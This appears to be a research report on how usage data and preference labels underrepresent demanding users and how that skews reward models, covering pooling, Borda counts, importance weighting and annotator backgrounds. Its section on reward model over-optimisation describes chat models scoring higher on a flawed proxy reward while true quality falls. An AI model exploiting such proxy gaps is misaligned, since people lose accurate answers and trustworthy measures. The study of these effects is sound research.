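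However, the report compares different people at one moment, while Hicke and Tomlinson followed the same people over time. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may always have been more capable, and that people who got poor results may have left before the data was collected. The Copilot study is better at detecting learning, but it covers only half a year of use of a 2024 product. Together, the studies suggest that a developer who wants to know what demanding users ask should look for those users directly, because waiting for typical users to become demanding would take a long time and might not work.

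### Do skilled users meet more failures?

Potts and Sudhof studied how users' skill relates to their results. They drew 1,000 English conversations for each month between May 2023 and July 2025 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. For each of the roughly 27,000 transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency with AI on four levels, based on behaviour such as refining a request over several turns or questioning an answer. To find failures, three models separately noted signs of trouble, and a final model assessed their notes. It classed a failure as visible if the user reacted to it, and invisible if the conversation carried on as though nothing was wrong.

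Potts and Sudhof excluded two groups of transcripts from their main analysis that would have distorted the results. About 4,300 transcripts used versions of one viral prompt for generating pictures, and about 1,650 came from what looks like an automated character in a gaming group. This left 20,969 transcripts.

| | Most fluent | Least fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity (1–5) | 3.1 | 1.5 |
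| Conversations in which the user worked through the task with the model | 93% | under 1% |
| Conversations with at least one sign of failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Share that were invisible | 22% | 86% |

Potts and Sudhof call it a paradox that more skilled users ran into more failures. Their explanation is that fluent users attempt harder tasks and object when something goes wrong, while novices accept poor answers without noticing the problems.

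Multiplying the percentages shows that about 38 per cent of the most fluent users' conversations contained a purely visible failure, compared with 3 per cent for the least fluent. Purely invisible failures were less common among the most fluent users, at about 14 per cent compared with 21. The extra failures among fluent users were therefore all ones to which the user reacted at some point.

This would happen if fluent users push models to their limits, but also if they got no worse answers than anyone else and complained more. For example, two pharmacists might receive the same wrong advice about tacrolimus. The first objects, so the transcript contains both a visible failure and evidence of fluency. The second says thank you, and the labelling models might still catch the mistake, but only if they know the pharmacology. Pushing back therefore makes a failure more likely to be recorded and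 also raises the user's fluency score, so fluency and recorded failures would be correlated even if the tasks were equally difficult.

Potts and Sudhof tried to separate these influences with a regression. After adjusting for the number of turns, the task's complexity and the number of fluent behaviours, they found that higher fluency was associated with more success. But conversations often become longer because something has gone wrong, so adjusting for length may hide some of the failures that made fluent users' conversations long. The complexity ratings have a similar weakness, because the model rated each task after reading the whole transcript, and a request may look more complex after ten turns of refinement.

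WildChat's contributors are anonymous, so the labels describe how somebody behaved in one conversation, not what kind of user they are in general. The same person might question every line of a contract and then accept the first recipe offered in another conversation.

It would be a poor use of the study to quote the 64 per cent as a failure rate for difficult requests.

### Why WildChat resembles a crowd of heavy users

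WildChat matters beyond this study because researchers have also used it to train models and to build benchmarks such as WildBench, a test made from difficult real requests. WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. It was offered on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so it probably attracted people who already knew a lot about AI.

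Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot, using conversations from before September 2024. These are some of the topics, as shares of conversations among the least active (1–10 days) and most active (26 or more days) users:

| Topic | Copilot, least active | Copilot, most active | WildChat, least active | WildChat, most active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
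| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Even people who used WildChat on only a few days asked for far more code and fiction than Copilot's heaviest users did. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the full range of topics using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they differ. WildChat's divergence from Copilot was 0.28 for the least active Copilot users and 0.19 for the most active, so WildChat is closer to the heavy users but doesn't match them. Some of the difference probably comes from the products, because Bing Copilot was part of a search engine and people used it to look things up.

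Potts and Sudhof found very few highly fluent users in the same collection. This is compatible with Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that it is full of power users, because Hicke and Tomlinson looked mainly at what people asked for, while Potts and Sudhof looked at how people behaved once they had an answer. Someone can request code or stories every day without ever checking the result.

If a developer takes prompts from WildChat, the skew means annotators would see plenty of requests like the novelist's, probably more than in an ordinary log, but fewer medical questions than Copilot's users ask. Requests like the pharmacist's would be no better represented than before. A benchmark built from the same prompts could show that a model had improved for programmers and fiction writers but leave its value to most other people uncertain.

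WildChat is also repetitive. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39 per cent of the full collection consists of templated requests, whose first 500 characters appear in at least 100 conversations. The gaming character alone accounts for about 200,000 conversations. The most common templates mostly arrived in bursts after September 2024, when people seem to have run scripts through the free service. A developer who drew prompts at random without removing duplicates would pay annotators to judge the same few requests repeatedly.

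### People who run agents

A user can hand a coding agent a whole piece of work, so one prompt can start hours of activity. Very long runs were still rare when Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) appeared in February. The median turn in Claude Code, from the user's prompt until Claude stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns were changing, which an average over all users would not have shown. The 99.9th-percentile turn nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened slightly as new users arrived.

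Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that newcomers check each step in advance, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when they see a problem. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply technical information it lacked.

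Codex users have moved towards larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who submitted at least one job estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. By May, according to OpenAI, about 70 per cent had submitted one estimated at more than an hour. Virtualization Review (2026) pointed out that these estimates cover only people who let OpenAI train on their requests, and OpenAI itself describes the thresholds as directional.

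An eight-hour job for a person may take an agent much less time, so these figures do not measure how long the agents ran. But OpenAI does report running times for its own staff. By June 2026, employees at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, equivalent to more than two and a half agents running around the clock. These employees have unlimited use and work with the people who build the tools, so for now they are far from typical.

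Among people who use agents, knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than training as a programmer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate the user's command of the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An accountant who has never written Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Most of this gap was associated with differences in the work and the people. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each of the four steps up the expertise scale was associated with 9 per cent more actions and 13 per cent more output, so an expert's prompt led to about 40 per cent more actions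 and 60 per cent more output than a novice's.

Anthropic also had better evidence of success than is usually available from a chat log. It counted a session as a verified success only if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was a concrete sign of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices had verified successes in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4 per cent for novices and 15 per cent for experts. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

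These results support Potts and Sudhof's view that capable users get more out of a model when the work is difficult, using measures that depend less on whether the user complained. The measures still depend partly on how users behave, however. The model rated expertise partly by whether users corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, and experts may be more likely to ask for the tests that later count as proof of success. Occupation made less difference, with software professionals reaching verified success in 30 per cent of their sessions and everyone else in 26 per cent.

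Anthropic excluded sessions with no person present, although it says they make up a substantial share of activity. If an agent started by a script makes a mistake overnight, nobody is there to interrupt it, and the log may contain no complaint.

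## How would a gap between labellers and users distort a reward model?

Developers usually test a reward model on preference labels held out from its training. These labels come from the same annotators and kinds of prompt as the training data, so a reward model can do well on the test and still misjudge the answers that demanding users get. How badly it misjudges them depends on how the gap between labellers and users arises. The examples below use invented numbers to illustrate the differences.

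### Too few labels from the tail

Suppose 2 per cent of a developer's labelled pairs come from the tail, here meaning the unusual requests that demanding users send. The reward model picks the better answer in 75 per cent of ordinary pairs. In tail pairs it manages only 50 per cent, which is no better than tossing a coin. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 75% + 0.02 × 50% = 74.5%

If the reward model had been as accurate on the tail as elsewhere, it would have scored 75 per cent. Even in a test of 10,000 pairs, chance typically shifts the score by about 0.4 percentage points, so the developer could easily miss a complete failure on the tail.

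Now suppose that the same kinds of request make up 30 per cent of the messages people send after launch. Accuracy per message is

0.70 × 75% + 0.30 × 50% = 67.5%

A tail of 30 per cent is possible, because a minority of users can account for most of a model's use. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, the fifth of users classed as power users ran 59 per cent of all tasks and used about 62 per cent of tokens. They were heavy users by definition, so their share was bound to be large, and their tasks need not have been unusual.

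The figure of 50 per cent is harder to defend. A reward model starts out as a language model, which has already learned some pharmacology, and training it on labels for ordinary medical questions may make it more accurate on rare ones. That training may also make it less accurate on them, as it might with the tacrolimus question, possibly lowering its accuracy below 50 per cent.

### Opposing preferences in one score

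More labels from the tail would reduce that error, but they may not help when people with different preferences label the same requests and the developer pools their choices.

Take two answers to one question, the first confident and the second carefully qualified. Most annotators choose the confident answer with probability 0.7, while experts choose it with probability 0.1. If experts supply 5 per cent of the labels, the confident answer wins with probability

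0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67

With an expert share of s, the probability that the confident answer is preferred is 0.7 − 0.6s. When that probability is 0.67, the best-fitting score gap under the Bradley–Terry model is log(0.67 / 0.33), or +0.71 in favour of the confident answer.

| Experts' share of labels | Probability that the confident answer wins | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | +0.85 |
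| 5% | 0.67 | +0.71 |
| 20% | 0.58 | +0.32 |
| 33.3% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| 100% | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Nearly all the experts prefer the qualified answer, but they supply only 5 per cent of the labels, so they barely change the score gap. The qualified answer scores higher only when experts supply more than a third of the labels. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same proportions would only estimate the gap of +0.71 more precisely.

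In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of pooling with annotators simulated by GPT-4. They trained a single reward model on a mixture of labels from two groups with different preferences, and varied the ratio between the groups.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
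| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than chance. Chakraborty and colleagues also report that total accuracy fell from 68.6 to 56.8 per cent, but that figure counts the two groups equally. If the test labels had come in the same 10:1 ratio as the training labels, total accuracy would have been 68.9 per cent, slightly better than with the balanced mixture, and a developer running the usual test would have seen no problem. Real groups probably overlap more than simulated ones, so the drop for a real minority may be smaller.

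The loss was smaller when Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, measured the effect of pooling with human labels. They used comparisons published by Bai and colleagues, half judged by annotators for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels agreed with 72.6 per cent of held-out helpfulness judgements, while one trained on both kinds agreed with 68.2 per cent. The pooled data mixed two sets of instructions rather than two kinds of people, but the problem is the same because the reward model's input doesn't show which standard the annotator applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information *hidden context*.

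### Lukewarm coffee and the Borda count

A pooled reward model can also favour something that nobody wanted. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one annotator loves iced coffee and another loves hot coffee. For each comparison, one of the two is picked at random to taste two coffees of random temperatures, and the data don't record which annotator it was. A model trained on their choices learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys.

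Dumoulin and colleagues then replaced temperature with sentence length. One simulated annotator favoured short sentences and the other long ones, and the trained model wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either annotator's own model did. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. So the problem was that the training method assumed one annotator when there were two, not that tastes varied. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same technique failed on the sentences.

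Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks answers by their *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another candidate answer. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels as well as it can, each answer's predicted win rate against the other candidates equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

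The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly, so real reward models follow the rule only roughly.

For example, suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank a confident answer first, a qualified one second and a curt one last. The other 40 per cent rank the qualified answer first, the curt one second and the confident one last.

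| | Wins against confident | Wins against qualified | Wins against curt | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Qualified | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Curt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The qualified answer gets the highest score, although most annotators would choose the confident one over it. Without the curt answer, the confident one would win by 60 to 40. So the winner depends partly on which weak answers the chat model happened to produce. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that even near-copies of one answer can change the scores, and chat models produce plenty of those.

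Compromise suits the experts in this example, but it won't always suit demanding users. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A novelist may want the kind of prose that divides annotators. Many developers also reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority vote before training. In this example the confident answer would then win, and in the earlier case with 5 per cent experts, the experts would have no influence on that pair.

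Preference labels also don't record how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention them less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of users lose 1 point from reading about the grants and the other 20 per cent gain 20. Mentioning them would benefit users by 3.2 points on average, but four in five users would prefer an answer that left the grants out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The same problem arises in the pharmacist's case, because a label from someone who slightly prefers a reassuring tone counts as much as one from someone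 who has seen tacrolimus poisoning.

### What optimisation adds

A flawed score does little harm until a developer uses it to choose or shape answers. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling, in which the chat model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimisation for that score.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising more strongly against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large model, then optimised against the smaller ones. As optimisation increased, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's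 score for the same answers rose at first and later fell, an effect known as over-optimisation.

For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed the curve

R = d(a − b·d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. The distance d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the chat model would ordinarily write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n sampling equals log n − (n − 1)/n. True quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and by d = a/b all the improvement has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

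Part of the explanation is that the highest of a thousand scores is probably due partly to luck. But Gao and colleagues showed that ordinary random error would only make the gains smaller than expected, not turn them into losses, so the later fall suggests that the reward models also made systematic mistakes. If a reward model is right about tail requests only half the time, best-of-n sampling amounts to choosing at random, and if it is right less often than that, sampling more answers will tend to make the outcome worse from the start.

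Reinforcement learning can turn a modest majority preference into a nearly unanimous one. If the chat model can fit the objective described in the first section perfectly, the final odds between two answers are the initial odds multiplied by exp(score gap / β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the confident and qualified answers start out equally likely and the score gap is the pooled value of +0.71.

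| β | Final share of confident answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a 51 to 49 split in preferences is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. They call the extreme case *preference collapse* and show that the penalty doesn't always prevent it, even if the reward model represents the annotators perfectly. The penalty can also preserve any biases the starting model has.

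Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, designed to make the chat model give each answer as often as people prefer it. In tests on two small language models, it reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 and 41 per cent. This approach makes sense for matters of taste, but it would work poorly for the pharmacist's question, which has a right answer that the chat model should give every time. The model would instead give the majority's answer two times in three and the experts' answer the rest of the time.

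More labels let a developer optimise harder, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, again used a large reward model as the judge. They trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to select the best of up to 8,192 answers. The best true score they could reach rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, though for some of the models a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The pattern held when they randomly reversed a third of the labels.

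Their theory implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of labels. That logarithm is about 11.5 for 100,000 labels and about 7.6 for 2,000. If only the 2,000 tail labels were informative about tail requests, a limit chosen for the whole dataset would be too loose for those requests. This is a rough extrapolation, since labels on ordinary requests probably help too.

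The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train the chat model directly on preference labels. But all these experiments used a single model as the standard of quality, so they measure how much quality is lost when a model learns that standard imperfectly. None of them included a group of users who disagreed with the labellers.

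### Giving tail labels more weight

In the coverage example, the tail supplied 2 per cent of the labels and 30 per cent of the messages. A developer who knows both figures can correct the imbalance with *importance weights*. Each label's weight is the share of its kind of request among messages, divided by its share among labels:

tail: 0.30 / 0.02 = 15

everything else: 0.70 / 0.98 ≈ 0.71

Multiplying each label's loss by its weight makes the average loss over the labels match, in expectation, the average over users' messages. The tail then counts in training in proportion to its share of traffic.

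The correction makes the data noisier, because a small number of labels now counts for a great deal. Survey statisticians estimate the cost by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. With 100,000 labels, of which 2,000 come from the tail, this gives

100,000² / (2,000 × 15² + 98,000 × 0.714²) ≈ 20,000

The weighted dataset is about as informative as 20,000 labels collected in the right proportions, but only 2,000 of its labels come from the tail. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. That threshold doesn't apply directly here, because the other 98,000 labels also help, but 2,000 is a small number to cover pharmacy, tax law and fiction.

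Importance weighting also depends on a condition that *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) sets out, which is that the mix of inputs may change between training and use, but the right label for a given input must stay the same. If annotators chose the dangerous tacrolimus answer because they lacked the knowledge to judge it, a weight of 15 makes their mistake count fifteen times as much in training. In the pooling example, giving more weight to expert *requests* does not help if ordinary annotators judged them, so the developer would have to give more weight to the experts' own *choices*.

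Weights also cannot make up for requests that no annotator saw. If such requests have a share of zero among the labels, their weight would be 0.30 / 0, which is undefined, and there is no label to apply it to. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound on a reward model's error after deployment that has the same limit. The bound combines the error on the training data with a measure of how far the deployed cases have moved from that data, and it holds only if the training data could have included every deployed case.

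Weighting can work where the conditions do hold. During reinforcement learning, the chat model's answers drift away from those the annotators compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrained the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to labelled answers that resembled the current ones, and got significantly better results on summaries and chat. These weights corrected for a change in the answers, not for a difference between annotators and users.

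The closest example of weighting by user activity comes from recommender systems. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) gave extra weight to very active users with unusual tastes, which improved their recommendations without worsening those for people with mainstream tastes. But a recommender system learns from its users' own choices, whereas a reward model wouldn't learn heavy users' judgements just because their requests were given more weight.

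### Training for the worst-served group

Importance weights require the developer to know how much each group uses the model. Worst-group training doesn't, because it tries to minimize the largest error for any group, regardless of the groups' sizes. It needs only a group name on each label.

The version in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives every group a starting weight. When the model does badly on a label from a group, that group's weight goes up, and the next update to the model counts the group more heavily. Groups that the model already serves well lose influence. The method trains the chat model directly, without a separate reward model.

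In small simulations, this beat importance weighting when the groups differed in both size and preferences. When the groups disagreed but were equally large, weighting by size had no effect because there was no size imbalance to correct. Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small language model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and improved the results for the worst-served country. If they numbered the countries in the order they listed them, the two that needed help were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so weighting by size would have reduced its influence.

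However, Ramesh and colleagues told the model which group each prompt came from. Without that information, worst-group training can do little about a direct conflict between groups. In the pooling example, one group chooses the confident answer with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.1. If the reward model can't tell the groups apart, the larger of their two losses is smallest when it predicts 0.5. The majority then can't overrule the experts, but both answers get the same score, whether experts supplied 5 per cent of the labels or 50. A chat model would need some sign that the user is a pharmacist, and the user may not give one.

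Chakraborty and colleagues designed a method that doesn't need to be told which group each annotator belongs to. It sorts annotators by which of several reward models best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. It then trains the chat model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. On the first of their three datasets, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 57.5 per cent of the time by the majority group's standards and 60 per cent by the minority's. With a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture of the two groups' preferences, the figures were 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. The test used only 50 prompts, so the small gain for the majority may be chance.

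Other methods vary the same idea. *PAFO* (2026) first trains a reward model on everyone's labels, then trains a copy further on the minority's labels. *TPO* (2026) is designed to handle errors in the labels, prompts and group weights at once. All of them need at least a few labels that express what the minority wants. Ramesh and colleagues add that worst-group training offers no real advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that it can worsen average performance.

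### Tests on unfamiliar requests

Researchers have tested reward models on data unlike their training data, although not on the split between ordinary and demanding users. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used three public datasets of helpfulness preferences and three of harmlessness preferences. They trained a small reward model on one dataset, had it label further pairs for a larger model, and then tested both models on the other datasets of the same kind.

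In a study by Le and colleagues, gains on the training dataset did not reliably carry over to other datasets. One large model beat its small teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the harmlessness dataset it had learned from, but by only 0.52 points on another. A second training method produced a clear improvement on the training dataset but scored 0.39 points below the teacher on a different one. The researchers reduced the problem by keeping the larger model's internal representations close to where they had started, though one model still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset. The labels came from a weaker model, and the datasets differed in their prompts, styles of answer and labelling rules, so the study can't show which of these differences caused the weaker results.

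Small changes in wording can matter more than a change of subject. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which use a language model's own probabilities as scores. Both kinds were about 97 per cent accurate on mathematics like their training data. On a mathematics test with different wording, the ordinary reward model scored 99 per cent and the implicit one 52 per cent. When the subject changed instead, the implicit models matched or outperformed the ordinary ones. Two reward models with the same accuracy on familiar data can therefore behave very differently for people who phrase requests unusually.

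A search for research published since 2025 found no study that scored one reward model separately for light and heavy users. The search did not specifically target comparisons by users' skill or session length, so those may exist. Without such a study, the size of the loss for demanding users can only be inferred from simulated groups and tests on other datasets.

The missing experiment would be simple. A developer could take requests from demanding users, have both ordinary annotators and experts judge the same pairs of answers, and compare the reward model's choices with each group's. If the model's choices matched the annotators' but not the experts', the cause would be whose preferences it had learned, and more labels from the same annotators would not help. If its choices often differed from both groups', the more likely cause would be that its training data included too few requests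 of that kind.

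## How much does an annotator's background change the labels?

Researchers have often compared annotators by race, gender, age, politics or country, but hardly ever by how much they use chat models. These comparisons show how much labels can change depending on who supplies them. A few studies have also measured how those changes affect a trained model, and have so far found modest effects.

### Judging what is fair

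Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, asked 1,000 online workers about pairs of social media comments, many of them offensive. The comments in each pair had similar meanings but referred to different groups of people. Each worker said, for 20 pairs, whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. The table gives each group of workers' odds of accepting this unequal treatment, divided by the odds for a comparison group.

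| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | Graduates | 0.56 |
| High school only | Graduates | 0.79 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 |
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 |
| White | Non-White | 0.94 (not significant) |
| Men | Women | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) |

These are mostly small differences. If 30 per cent of graduates accepted unequal treatment, an odds ratio of 0.79 would mean that about 25 per cent of people with only a high-school education did. The researchers had also picked 1,500 pairs that divided earlier annotators, so ordinary pairs might show less of a gap. (Their text describes the age effect the other way round, but the regression shows older people objecting more often to unequal treatment.)

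Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers on one group's labels at a time and tested each classifier on every group's labels. For race, the balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50 per cent, was as follows:

| Whose labels trained the classifier | Tested on non-White annotators | Tested on White annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Non-White annotators | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White annotators | 58.4% | 66.5% |
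| Everyone | 57.4% | 64.5% |

The classifier trained on non-White annotators' labels was the worst of the three at predicting those annotators' labels. A classifier trained on men's labels predicted women's answers better than men's. The choice of annotators therefore changed the classifiers, but training on a group's labels did not reliably make a classifier better at predicting that group's answers. The amount of data from each group, and how much its members disagreed, may explain part of this. The classifiers also learned from annotators' guesses about what the average American would say, because the researchers had too few personal opinions to train on.

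### From ratings to a chat model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, extended the test to chat models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate the answers that a model with no safety training gave to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe differences in odds, not in average scores.

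The researchers then trained seven language models on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Liberal and White participants had rated emotional awareness more harshly, so stricter ratings apparently produced models with more of it. But GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models, and its scoring may be closer to how liberal and White raters judge emotional awareness.

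How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 points for training on the majority rating for each answer. This 8.4-point difference is more than twice the gap between the models trained on men's and women's ratings. Training on every rating also gives a model more examples, but averaging the ratings leaves only one label per answer and still cut toxicity by 22.9 points. Majority voting therefore seems to discard useful information about how strongly people felt. Training only on answers that all raters agreed on cut toxicity by just 3.9 points, probably because raters disagreed about 85 per cent of answers, which left little data.

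Reward models already in use also fit some groups' opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared how reward models scored possible answers to survey questions with the answers different groups of people chose. When the groups were ranked by how closely a model matched their opinions, the order was similar for every model tested. The cause is therefore probably something the models share, but that could be either their annotators or the pretraining text of the underlying language models.

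### Requests in African American Language

People's backgrounds also affect how they write requests. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used rules to rewrite the requests and answers in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, and repeated the test.

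All 17 models became less accurate, 12 of them by a statistically significant amount. On average, they picked the better answer in about 78 per cent of cases before the rewriting and 74 per cent after. The most accurate model fell from 89 to 85 per cent, and the two worst affected lost 7 points. When a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in mainstream English, one reward model correctly preferred a refusal. After the rules removed the word "is" from the request, it preferred an answer that supplied a PIN.

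Mire and colleagues changed the text, not the annotators, so their experiment can't show whether Black annotators would have prevented the drop in accuracy. They suggest that the drop arose partly because preference datasets contain little African American Language, which would be a difference in prompts. Reward models might also be less accurate for a pharmacist who writes in clinical shorthand, though the experiment did not cover professional language.

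The rewriting itself may account for some of the loss. In an earlier study, linguistics students rated text made with some of the same rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The 17 models also gave the rewritten answers lower scores than the originals, but this bias was much less consistent in a separate test on texts that people had written. In that test, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly tweets with no request attached, so they were a poor match for what reward models normally score.

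### Asking people in more countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree.

Personal characteristics had some influence on what people chose to discuss. Of the links the researchers tested between characteristics and topics, 11 per cent were significant at a level that chance alone would reach about 1 per cent of the time. Older people, for example, talked more about elections and travel. But people from very different backgrounds raised each topic, often in nearly the same words.

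The ranking of the models also depended on who rated them. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences are probably noise, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied widely. Rankings changed with the subject too. Zephyr-7B ranked high in conversations about controversies but not when people could talk about anything they liked.

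To see how such differences might affect users, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, people who were not men tended to get a model they liked less than the one a representative group would have picked. When 100 White Americans chose, average satisfaction across the whole American sample went up, but non-White participants were worse off. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45 per cent of the time when they saw it alongside up to three others. The simulated groups chose among finished models, so the results do not show how much training a new model on one group's ratings would change it.

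### When all the answers are alike

A varied panel helps only if its members can choose between answers that differ in ways they care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere, 2026) tested whether chat models offer that choice. Its 15,000 participants, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, read everyday requests and chose between answers written to reflect different values. Some answers differed on religious tradition or secular reasoning, for example, and others on individual freedom or economic security.

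People in every country varied widely in the values they preferred. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular reasoning and individual freedom. Only 41 per cent of people had preferences within the range the models covered. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because chance would have spread the people out more than the models. Each person's position was based on about 14 choices, and each model's on about 40 requests answered 20 times each.

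The lack of variety in the answers limits what training can achieve. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had an AI judge choose, for each PRISM request, the answer that best fitted a given set of values, and trained models on those choices. The trained models expressed those values hardly more often than before, because the answers had differed too little. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented "diverse values". Models fine-tuned on choices between these answers beat the originals in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

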